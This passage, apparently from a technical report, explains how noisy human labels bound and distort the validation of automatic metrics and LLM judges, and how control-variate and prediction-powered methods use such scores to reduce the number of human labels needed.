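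Researchers could estimate how people split on each pair of responses, but with only a few labels per pair, people look more united than they are. If 60% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, and the winning response will get 76% of the labels on average. Using that share as the ceiling would set it at 76% when it should be 60%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a similar bias in emotion labels.

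The formula also ignores ties, which caused most of the disagreements that Casu and colleagues recorded. The 72.4% agreement in *ReFigBench* covers only labels that favoured one side. With ties as a third option, agreement fell to 51–53%, because people often chose ties and the judge's scores were rarely equal.

Finally, the consensus may be wrong. If annotators share a preference for confident responses, a metric that also scores those responses higher could reach the ceiling while a more accurate metric fell short.

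### The noise ceiling for ratings

For ratings, the ceiling depends on the reliability of the panel's average. As with Tiwari's nine annotators, the Spearman–Brown formula gives this reliability as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the reliability of one rating, which is the correlation between two people's ratings. If *r* is 0.5, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

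The ceiling is the square root of this number, about 0.87. Reliability is the correlation between the averages of two equally noisy panels. A perfect metric adds no noise, so it correlates more strongly with one panel than a second panel would.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this method to ratings of how safe places look in images. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, but each image had an average of 7.4 ratings, which gives a ceiling of 0.737 for correlation with the average ratings. The study's model had a correlation of 0.125 with individual ratings and 0.262 with the average ratings. The second figure is about 35% of the ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the model's poor performance.

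The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent and similar in size. It treats anything the raters share as true quality, including a shared bias. A high ceiling also doesn't mean a metric can get near it. The average scores of SummEval's crowdworkers were reliable enough to give a ceiling of about 0.91, but even the experts' average scores hardly correlated with them.

### How noisy labels make a judge look better

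Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed that uncertain human labels can make an automatic judge look as good as a person. One of their tests used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns show Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
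|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Even when all five people agreed, the judge disagreed with them 11% of the time. Its overall result in the first row looks as good as a person's because the contested items lower agreement between people more than they lower the judge's agreement with the majority.

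Random labels can appear to match people better than people match each other. If two people choose opposite responses, they don't agree at all, but a coin toss between the two responses will always match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues found this effect in simulations when enough items were uncertain.

However, the 1.00 in the second row is not a fair standard for the judge. The researchers selected those items because people agreed on them, and a new person would not always give the same answer. In the earlier model with 65% agreement, a fourth annotator would match a unanimous panel of three about 76% of the time. The judge's 89% might be no worse than the rate at which another person would match the panel.

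There is much less evidence on preference labels. In Elangovan and colleagues' analysis of MT-Bench comparisons between Claude v1 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 8 of 14 unanimous comparisons and 16 of 21 contested ones. A good judge should match the majority more often on the unanimous comparisons, but these samples are too small to show much.

Noisy labels can also make a metric look worse than it is. ROUGE-1's correlation with experts' coherence ratings on SummEval was 0.18 for all summaries and 0.36 for the 12% on which all three experts gave the same rating. Part of the increase may come from a wider range of quality among that 12%, since people tend to agree most about very good and very bad texts.

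Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human certainty. For matters of taste, they also propose binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which groups items by their most common human label, then compares the mix of human labels in each group with the mix of the judge's labels. Scores range from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they share no labels.

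This measure rewards a judge for reproducing the disagreement among people, but it can hide mistakes on single items. If 80% of the labels in a group are A and 20% are B, a judge that chooses A and B in the same proportions scores 0 even if it chooses B for the wrong items. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using the measure alongside the older ones.

### Models and people disagree about the same texts

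A fairer test compares a model with a person whose label did not help decide which items were clear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as identifying texts about fiscal policy. For each study, 13 language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, applied the same written rules to 100 texts. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

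Models agreed less with people in the studies where people agreed less with each other. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 between people. Excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model, the other 12 models averaged 0.47 to 0.64 with people. In the other seven studies, the human average was 0.28, and the same 12 models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with people.

The researchers then held back one person's label and checked whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-back label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% when they didn't. In the remaining studies, the rates were 81% and 65%. When people disagree about a text, a mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

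Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules. After researchers in one study wrote clearer definitions and explained how to classify mixed cases, agreement between people (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed with people more often, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. But the study has no independent record of the right answers, so people and models could be misreading some texts in the same way. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped write the rules, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The results may not fully apply to preference labels, because clearer rules can't determine which of two good poems someone prefers.

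### Could a judge replace one annotator?

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, checks whether a judge represents a panel as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three annotators, and the researchers suggest 50 to 100 items. For preference labels, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
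2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the judge matches and how many the left-out annotator matches.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin allows for the cost of human labels and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
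5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana and Ben choose response A, Cara chooses B, and the judge chooses A. The judge does better than Cara because it agrees with Ana and Ben and she doesn't. It ties with Ana because both agree with Ben but not with Cara.

Because of the margin, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person. For example, given enough items, a judge with a rate of 75% could pass against an expert with a rate of 85%.

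Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, and none passed on MT-Bench with a basic prompt. GPT-4o came closest, doing at least as well as the left-out expert 77% of the time. But MT-Bench had only about two labels per comparison in this test, so leaving one person out usually left only one other to match. None passed on SummEval with the basic prompt either, but two models reached the pass mark on average when the prompt included four examples.

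The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, but preference datasets often collect a few labels from each of many people. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. A judge passes if, in at least 95% of these samples, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. If alpha between people is 0.28, as it was for MultiPref, disagreement is 0.72, so a judge can lower alpha by about 0.07 and still pass.

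The researchers tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. On MultiPref, replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised average alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, while replacing it with Llama 3.1 8B's lowered alpha to 0.12.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, consists of images with known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the accurate judges were the ones that passed. Of the 45 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as people. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did.

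Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement between people (alpha) fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

Neither test can establish that a panel's labels are valid. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for labels such as preferences, a judge that always predicts the majority gets a perfect score on their main measure. Such a judge would repeat every mistake that most annotators make. Omar and colleagues say that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels.

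### When a metric contradicts a label

Human labels and automatic metrics can't fully validate each other, because a metric that agrees with the labels may share their bias, and when the two disagree, the label may be wrong. Someone has to check the disputed items against better evidence.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of check finds a bad label in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*. They had four language models jointly relabel 640 items from four datasets that recorded whether a text was factually consistent with a source. Two of the researchers then judged the items where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

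| Type of text | Items on which the models contradicted the label | Share of those with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 28% |

The original label was wrong in about 46% of all mismatches, and in over two thirds of those where the models were more than 95% confident. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check a label, but usually not to reverse it automatically. Training data may be an exception, because reversing labels that the models confidently rejected improved the resulting classifiers by up to 4%.

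Checking only the items where the models and the label disagree can raise the models' joint accuracy but never lower it, because any item on which both are wrong still counts as correct. Some of the reviewers' verdicts were also uncertain, as the two reviewers agreed on only 75.7% of items before discussing them.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a smaller check of the same kind. The label was wrong in 10 of 35 mismatches between OpenAI's o3-mini and the labels, and in 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. The paper warns that nobody had checked the items on which models and labels agreed, but speculates that shared errors are very rare there because those items are probably easier. That seems too optimistic for preference labels, since people and models can favour the same misleading style.

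In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns probabilities without an explanation, on data that included preference pairs. One team member, who could not see the labels or verdicts, reviewed 163 items where at least one judge had disagreed with the label. Both judges had disagreed with the label on 26 items from HaluEval, a test of whether evidence supports an answer. In 24 of those, the evidence contradicted or failed to support the label.

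On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs, GPT-6 and JEV both agreed with the labels 92.5% of the time. In a subset of 400 pairs, the two judges disagreed on 29. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 of these and with JEV on five, which puts GPT-6 three percentage points ahead on the subset. The review was inconclusive for the other seven.

These studies used language models to find suspicious labels, but a simpler metric might also help. Suppose single labels match the consensus 89% of the time, and a metric agrees with 74.2% of them, as BLEU did on Arena. If the metric's errors are independent of the annotators', it matches the consensus on about 81% of pairs, and the labels divide as follows:

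| Metric and label | Share of pairs | Labels that miss the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 74% | 3% |
| Disagree | 26% | 33% |

Reviewing the quarter of pairs with a mismatch would find about 80% of the labels that differ from the consensus, although two thirds of the reviewed labels would match it. The method would work less well in practice if voters and BLEU both favoured longer responses, because more of the errors would then be in the first row. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the pairs on which the metric and label agree. When a disputed pair is a matter of taste, they can collect more labels to see how opinion is split.

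### A good ranking does not make every verdict right

Developers often want to know which model is better overall, and a metric can rank models well even if it misjudges many individual pairs of responses. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* had 12 language models judge and rank 18 others, then compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which served as the standard. With prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's.

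The judges did much worse on models of similar quality. With a different set of prompts, AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Kendall correlation fell by about 0.25 when the researchers counted only models within roughly 40 Arena points of each other. GPT-4o therefore put about 12 more pairs of models in every hundred in the wrong order. A model with a 40-point lead is expected to win 56% of the time. The researchers had excluded models whose Arena scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so uncertainty in the human ranking alone does not explain the drop.

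The judges that were most accurate on single pairs were not always the best at ranking models, even when the researchers tested both abilities on the same prompts, responses and human labels. Sorting the judges by ranking ability gave an order very similar to the one in the Arena test, although that test used different models and prompts.

Elangovan and colleagues' MT-Bench data include a small example of a judge that agrees with humans more often but estimates their overall preference less accurately. In 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 as a judge matched the human majority 61% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The human majority preferred GPT-4's response in 53% of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred its own in 74% and Sonnet preferred GPT-4's in 45%. Sonnet's rate was closer to the human rate because its errors were split more evenly between the two models.

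A high correlation across 18 very different models comes mostly from comparisons that are easy to get right, so a developer choosing between two versions of the same model should test a judge on models that are about as similar to each other.

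## Can automatic scores reduce the number of human labels needed?

Automatic scores can reduce the number of human labels an evaluator needs, even when they are too inaccurate to replace those labels. The evaluator scores every comparison automatically, asks people to label a random sample, and uses their labels to correct the automatic result. In published tests, the best automatic scores have reduced the number of labels needed by roughly a tenth to a quarter, and BLEU has reduced it by less than 5%.

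### Correcting a metric instead of averaging it in

Suppose people prefer model A's responses 60% of the time and an LLM judge picks them 70% of the time. An evaluator who averages the two win rates will get about 65%, however many labels people provide, because averaging only halves the judge's bias.

Such a bias can change a ranking, because metrics favour some systems more than others. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes a summarisation contest in which developers tuned their systems for ROUGE. The systems eventually scored as well on ROUGE as human-written summaries, although human ratings had hardly improved.

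A better method uses the judge only to find out whether the labelled sample is typical. Suppose the judge scores 5,000 comparisons and people label a random 500 of them. In the sample, people prefer model A 62% of the time and the judge prefers it 73% of the time. Across all 5,000, the judge prefers it only 70% of the time. By chance, the sample seems to contain too many comparisons that favour A, so the human figure is probably a little high too. The evaluator therefore lowers it:

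corrected win rate = human win rate in sample − *α* × (judge's win rate in sample − judge's win rate overall)

If *α* is 0.5, the corrected win rate is 62 − 0.5 × 3 = 60.5%. The judge's bias affects both of its win rates, so the bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Statisticians call the judge's score a control variate, a quantity that is easy to obtain and correlated with one that is harder to obtain.

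The corrected win rate is unbiased for any fixed *α*, even if the judge is poor. The judge's win rate on a random sample is, on average, the same as on the full set, so the difference in brackets averages zero.

The choice of *α* determines how much random error remains. The variance of a corrected label is:

variance of labels − 2*α* × (covariance of labels and scores) + *α*² × (variance of scores)

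The variance is smallest when *α* equals the covariance between the scores and the labels divided by the variance of the scores. It is then 1 − *r*² times the original, where *r* is the correlation between the automatic scores and single human labels. The evaluator therefore needs a fraction *r*² fewer labels for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and saving half requires a correlation of about 0.71. A score that is negatively correlated with the labels also helps, because *α* becomes negative. If the correlation is zero, *α* is zero too, and the estimate is the ordinary average of the labels.

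In practice, evaluators estimate *α* from the labelled sample itself. This introduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues show that the bias shrinks much faster than the random error as the sample grows.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, has the same form. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) describes two versions. The original sets the weight on the automatic scores to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. The choice matters for weak metrics because, when scores and labels have the same variance and there are many unlabelled items, a weight of 1 reduces the error only if the correlation between scores and labels is above 0.5.

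The evaluator also needs many more scored comparisons than labelled ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives the saving as *r*² multiplied by the unlabelled share of all comparisons. With 500 labelled and 4,500 unlabelled comparisons, the evaluator gets 90% of the possible saving, but if people label every comparison, the saving is zero.

### What ROUGE saved in 2018

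Chaganty and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use control variates to evaluate language systems. They collected 10,000 judgements from crowdworkers on summaries of news articles and on answers to questions from the MS MARCO dataset. On the questions, ROUGE-L's average scores matched human averages well across systems, but its correlation with human judgements of one system's individual answers was only 0.31.

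A breakdown of 1,455 different answers shows where ROUGE-L went wrong:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Incorrect answers | 1.3% | 23.1% |

A high score was strong evidence that an answer was correct, but about three quarters of the correct answers had low scores. One correct definition of onomatopoeia scored only 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference's.

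Some references were also wrong. Annotators accepted only 73.5% of them, about two percentage points more than they accepted of the best system's answers. One question asked how far into a pregnancy someone can feel the fetus move, and the reference was "37 to 41 weeks", which is far too late. Two systems gave the same answer and earned a perfect score.

Across tasks and systems, the correction reduced the number of labels needed by about 7% to 13%, though some individual results were lower. For one question-answering system, a metric that compares sentence meanings reduced the number by only 3%, while ROUGE reduced it by 14%.

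Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method using only the labels and the metric's scores has a lower worst-case variance than their estimator, given fixed values for the variance of the labels and their covariance with the metric. In the abstract, they state more broadly that no unbiased estimator has a lower cost. But a method that also used the content of the prompts, or a good model of individual annotators, could do better, and they acknowledge the second possibility.

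### Disagreement limits the saving

A metric can predict which responses people will like on average, but not the random differences between the people who happen to label them. Let *ρ* be the metric's correlation with the average human judgement of each item, and let *γ* be the variance between annotators judging the same item divided by the variance between items. In units of the variance between items, the variance of a label is 1 + *γ* without the metric and 1 − *ρ*² + *γ* with it. The share of labels saved is therefore:

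saving = *ρ*² / (1 + *γ*)

For answer correctness, *γ* was 0.95. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.31, so it would save 0.096 / 1.95, or about 5%, of the human labels. A perfect metric, with a correlation of 1, would save only 51%. The table applies the formula to the other judgements in the study.

| What annotators judged | *γ* | Saving if *ρ* = 0.31 | Saving with a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
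| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 4% | 45% |
| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 5% | 50% |
| Correctness of an answer | 0.95 | 5% | 51% |
| Lack of repetition in a summary | 0.61 | 6% | 62% |
| How much editing a summary needed | 0.36 | 7% | 74% |

Asking people to edit a summary instead of rating its overall quality reduced *γ* by almost two thirds. For the same precision relative to the variation between summaries, edits would need about a third fewer labels. That saving does not make up for their higher price, about $0.40 per edited summary compared with $0.15 for a set of ratings. Chaganty and colleagues also note that changing the question changes what the evaluation measures. A summary may need little editing and still leave out the article's main point.

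A perfect metric could save at most a fraction 1 / (1 + *γ*) of the labels, which equals the correlation between two people's labels for the same items. Low agreement between annotators therefore limits the saving. In the earlier example with 65% agreement and a 60% win rate, the variance between pairs was 0.065 out of a total of 0.24, so even a metric that exactly predicted the share of people preferring each response would save only 27% of the labels.

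### Savings on win rates

Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on comparisons between language models, using three reward models and GPT-4 as automatic judges. They calculated the saving for each pair of models with at least 100 human labels, then averaged the results. Chatbot Arena had 121 such pairs and MT-Bench had 14.

| Automatic judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
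|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM after fine-tuning | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork after fine-tuning | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

These figures are squared correlations with single human labels, so they already reflect disagreement between annotators. Without further training, the best judges saved about 12% of labels on both datasets. At that rate, detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power would take about 690 labels instead of 784. The fine-tuned Skywork model's 24.8% saving would reduce this to about 590.

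The researchers fine-tuned the judge, meaning they trained it further, on existing human labels. For each language model in the test, they used only comparisons between the other models. The results therefore suggest that the saving in human labels carries over to new models, though only on the same kind of prompt.

The 24.8% saving does not account for the labels used for fine-tuning. Chatbot Arena already had these labels, about 33,000 of them, so no new ones were needed. An evaluator who had to collect that many first would need to run about 170 evaluations of this size to save as many labels as they had collected.

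The researchers also checked the predicted savings by repeatedly drawing random samples of labels, calculating the win rate with and without the correction, and comparing each result with the rate from all the labels. The error fell almost exactly as the formula predicted. When they relied on GPT-4 or the fine-tuned Skywork model alone, the error stayed high because of the judge's bias.

Zhou and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to estimate how many labels the method would save before deciding whether to use it. A pilot of 100 labels gives only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the true saving is 12%.

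### From agreement to labels saved

The saving depends on the correlation between the metric and human labels, but most studies of preference metrics instead report how often the two agree. The agreement rate *a* gives a rough estimate of the correlation. If there are no ties, and both the labels and the metric's choices are evenly split between the two models, the correlation is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, or 2*a* − 1, and the saving is (2*a* − 1)².

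The next table applies this to the agreement rates that Chang and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena votes. The savings are calculated, and nobody has measured them.

| Method | Agreement with voters | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model | 60.9% | 5% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 65.1% | 9% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% | 23% |
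| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% | 29% |

Even a crude preference for longer responses could save some labels, and the correction would stop it from favouring models that write long responses. But BLEU would probably save less than 23% of labels when an evaluator compares two particular models. By the same formula, GPT-4's measured saving of 12.2% corresponds to an agreement rate of only about 67%.

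One reason is that Chang and colleagues removed ties, while Zhou and colleagues counted them as half a win. Another is that BLEU's agreement rate comes from comparisons between many different models. Some of that agreement may reflect that strong models usually beat weak ones, which doesn't help estimate the win rate for a single pair. For example, a rule that always chooses the stronger of two models can agree with most of the labels, but it saves no labels because its score is the same for every comparison between those two models.

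### BLEU's small savings in translation

Gao and colleagues directly measured the savings in human labels for translation, using human ratings from six datasets in the annual WMT competitions. They wanted to estimate how much higher people rated one system than another. For each pair of systems, they calculated the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on each text. They then squared the correlation between these differences and averaged the result over all pairs.

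| Languages and year | BLEU's correlation across systems | Labels saved by BLEU | Labels saved by the best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 0.69 | 1.3% | 15.5% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 0.81 | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 0.66 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 0.76 | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 0.94 | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 0.90 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

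The best metric was always a learned one, from either the MetricX or the COMET family. The second column shows how well BLEU's average scores matched the human averages for whole systems. For Japanese to English, they matched almost perfectly, but BLEU saved under 2% of the labels. The saving depends on how well a metric predicts people's judgements of individual texts, and BLEU predicted these poorly.

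BLEU's 0.3% saving for English to Chinese may be partly due to how the software splits text. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and a version of BLEU that splits text into smaller units saved 3.9% on the same data, still far less than the best metric.

To check whether these figures predicted real savings, the researchers counted how many ratings they needed to detect a difference with 80% power, with and without each metric. Metrics with higher predicted savings saved more ratings in practice (correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across the six datasets).

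The correction also made the confidence intervals reliable. The 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

Most of these savings are smaller than the gain from having both systems translate the same texts. When Gao and colleagues used only human ratings, using different texts for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181%. Preference comparisons already have this advantage, because both responses answer the same prompt.

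### When the judge is no better than the model

The savings are also limited when the automatic judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that in this case, no method of correcting the judge with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The judge answers each question itself and marks the model right if their answers match, and the two make mistakes independently. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the truth gives the following savings:

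| Model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 99% | 49% |
| 80% | 99% | 94% |

When a model and an equally accurate judge give different answers, each is equally likely to be wrong, so the mismatch is weak evidence against the model. If the judge is much more accurate, a mismatch nearly always means the model made a mistake, and the saving in human labels can be far above 50%. The 50% limit therefore matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to judge them.

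The condition has a clear meaning only when there are right answers. For matters of taste, disagreement between annotators usually sets the tighter limit. In the earlier example, where people agreed 65% of the time, that limit was 27%.

### Votes that a site collects adaptively

The standard correction requires a random sample of comparisons, but sites such as Arena often choose which models to show based on earlier votes. They may compare closely ranked models more often, or show a new model frequently to rank it sooner. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for comparisons chosen this way.

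Rankings can remain very uncertain even on a large site. In October 2026, for example, the plausible ranks for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ranged from 1 to 29. The ranges for the top five models covered 27 ranks on average.

Uneven sampling can produce a wrong ranking, even with unlimited votes, when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit people's preferences. Suppose people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. The three models should tie, but if the site compares A with B far more often than the other pairs, the fitted scores will put A first and B last. If it mostly compares B with C, the scores will put B first.

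PP-Rank corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that was certain to appear. PP-Rank then uses an LLM judge's predictions on unlabelled prompts and subtracts the judge's average error, measured against the human votes. It weights the judge separately for each pair of models, so the judge has less influence on pairs where its predictions are poor.

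Sargent and colleagues proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for large numbers of votes if prompts are drawn independently from an unchanging population and the site chooses each pair before seeing the vote on it. Each pair's chance of appearing must also stay above some minimum and eventually approach a fixed value. With large samples, adding the judge never increases the total variance of the estimates.

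The site has to keep collecting human votes on each pair, however well the judge predicts people's average preferences. If the chance of showing a pair shrinks to zero, the error in its estimated win rate falls more slowly than usual, so four times as many votes no longer halve it. The exception is a judge that predicts every individual vote perfectly, which is impossible when people disagree.

In tests with real prompts and responses, PP-Rank gave narrower intervals than human votes alone. In simulated data, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. It saved money by choosing cheaper comparisons, such as those that avoid an expensive model, so the 53% is not comparable with the 24.8% that Zhou and colleagues report.

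### How the correction can go wrong

With few labels, a weak metric can make the estimate worse, because the evaluator also has to estimate *α*. If scores and labels are normally distributed, estimating *α* from *n* labels multiplies the variance by (*n* − 2) / (*n* − 3). With 20 labels, a metric therefore has to save more than about 5.6% to help. BLEU's savings in translation were all below that. Xu and Sun write that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

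Small samples can also make evaluators too confident. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 labels, a standard test with the correction found a difference between two equal systems up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate was only slightly too high when the same test used human labels alone. For small samples, they suggest a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the score differences many times to see how large a gap can arise by chance. This test kept the rate of false results close to 5%, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

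The correction can make the estimate worse if the labelled sample is unrepresentative. Suppose two models are equally good and half of the prompts are about code. The judge is unbiased on code but overstates model A's win rate by 10 points on everything else, so it gives A an overall win rate of 55%. If people label only code, both they and the judge will put A at 50% in the sample. With *α* set to 1, the corrected win rate is 50 − (50 − 55) = 55%, whereas the labels alone would have given the correct 50%.

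The same problem arises if an evaluator reuses labels from pairs selected because a metric and an earlier label disagreed. Those labels make the metric look less accurate than it is. An evaluator can include them only by weighting each label according to its chance of selection, as PP-Rank does.

Human labels for one model's responses may not correct a judge's errors on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this for tasks with right answers, correcting scores based on how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. An evaluator can measure these two rates once and reuse them if they are the same for every model, but if they differ, the corrected scores can favor the worse model.

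For example, suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%. The judge grades 75% of A's answers correctly but only 60% of B's, and these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. It will accept 55% of A's answers and 53% of B's. Correcting A's score gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 60%, which is its true accuracy. Applying the same correction to B gives (0.53 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 56%, so the better model appears to be four points worse.

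Fiedler found such a reversal with real models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 12B than for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Collecting some labels for every model is safest, but it reduces the saving.

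A metric may also work well on some prompts and badly on others. Xu and Sun give a mathematical example in which an informative score correlates positively with the labels in one region and negatively in another. The two cancel, so the ordinary correction saves no labels. Using the score in only one region reduces the variance without adding bias, as long as the evaluator applies the same rule to labelled and unlabelled items. In preference data, length might behave like this if people liked extra detail in short answers but not in long ones.

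None of these methods can correct a bias in the human labels. Chaganty and colleagues define the target as the average of infinitely many judgements by annotators like those in the study, so an "unbiased" estimate matches that average in expectation, whether or not the annotators are right. If most annotators overlook errors in confident responses, the method will treat a more accurate metric as biased and adjust its result towards their mistakes, and the narrower confidence interval will make the wrong result look more certain.
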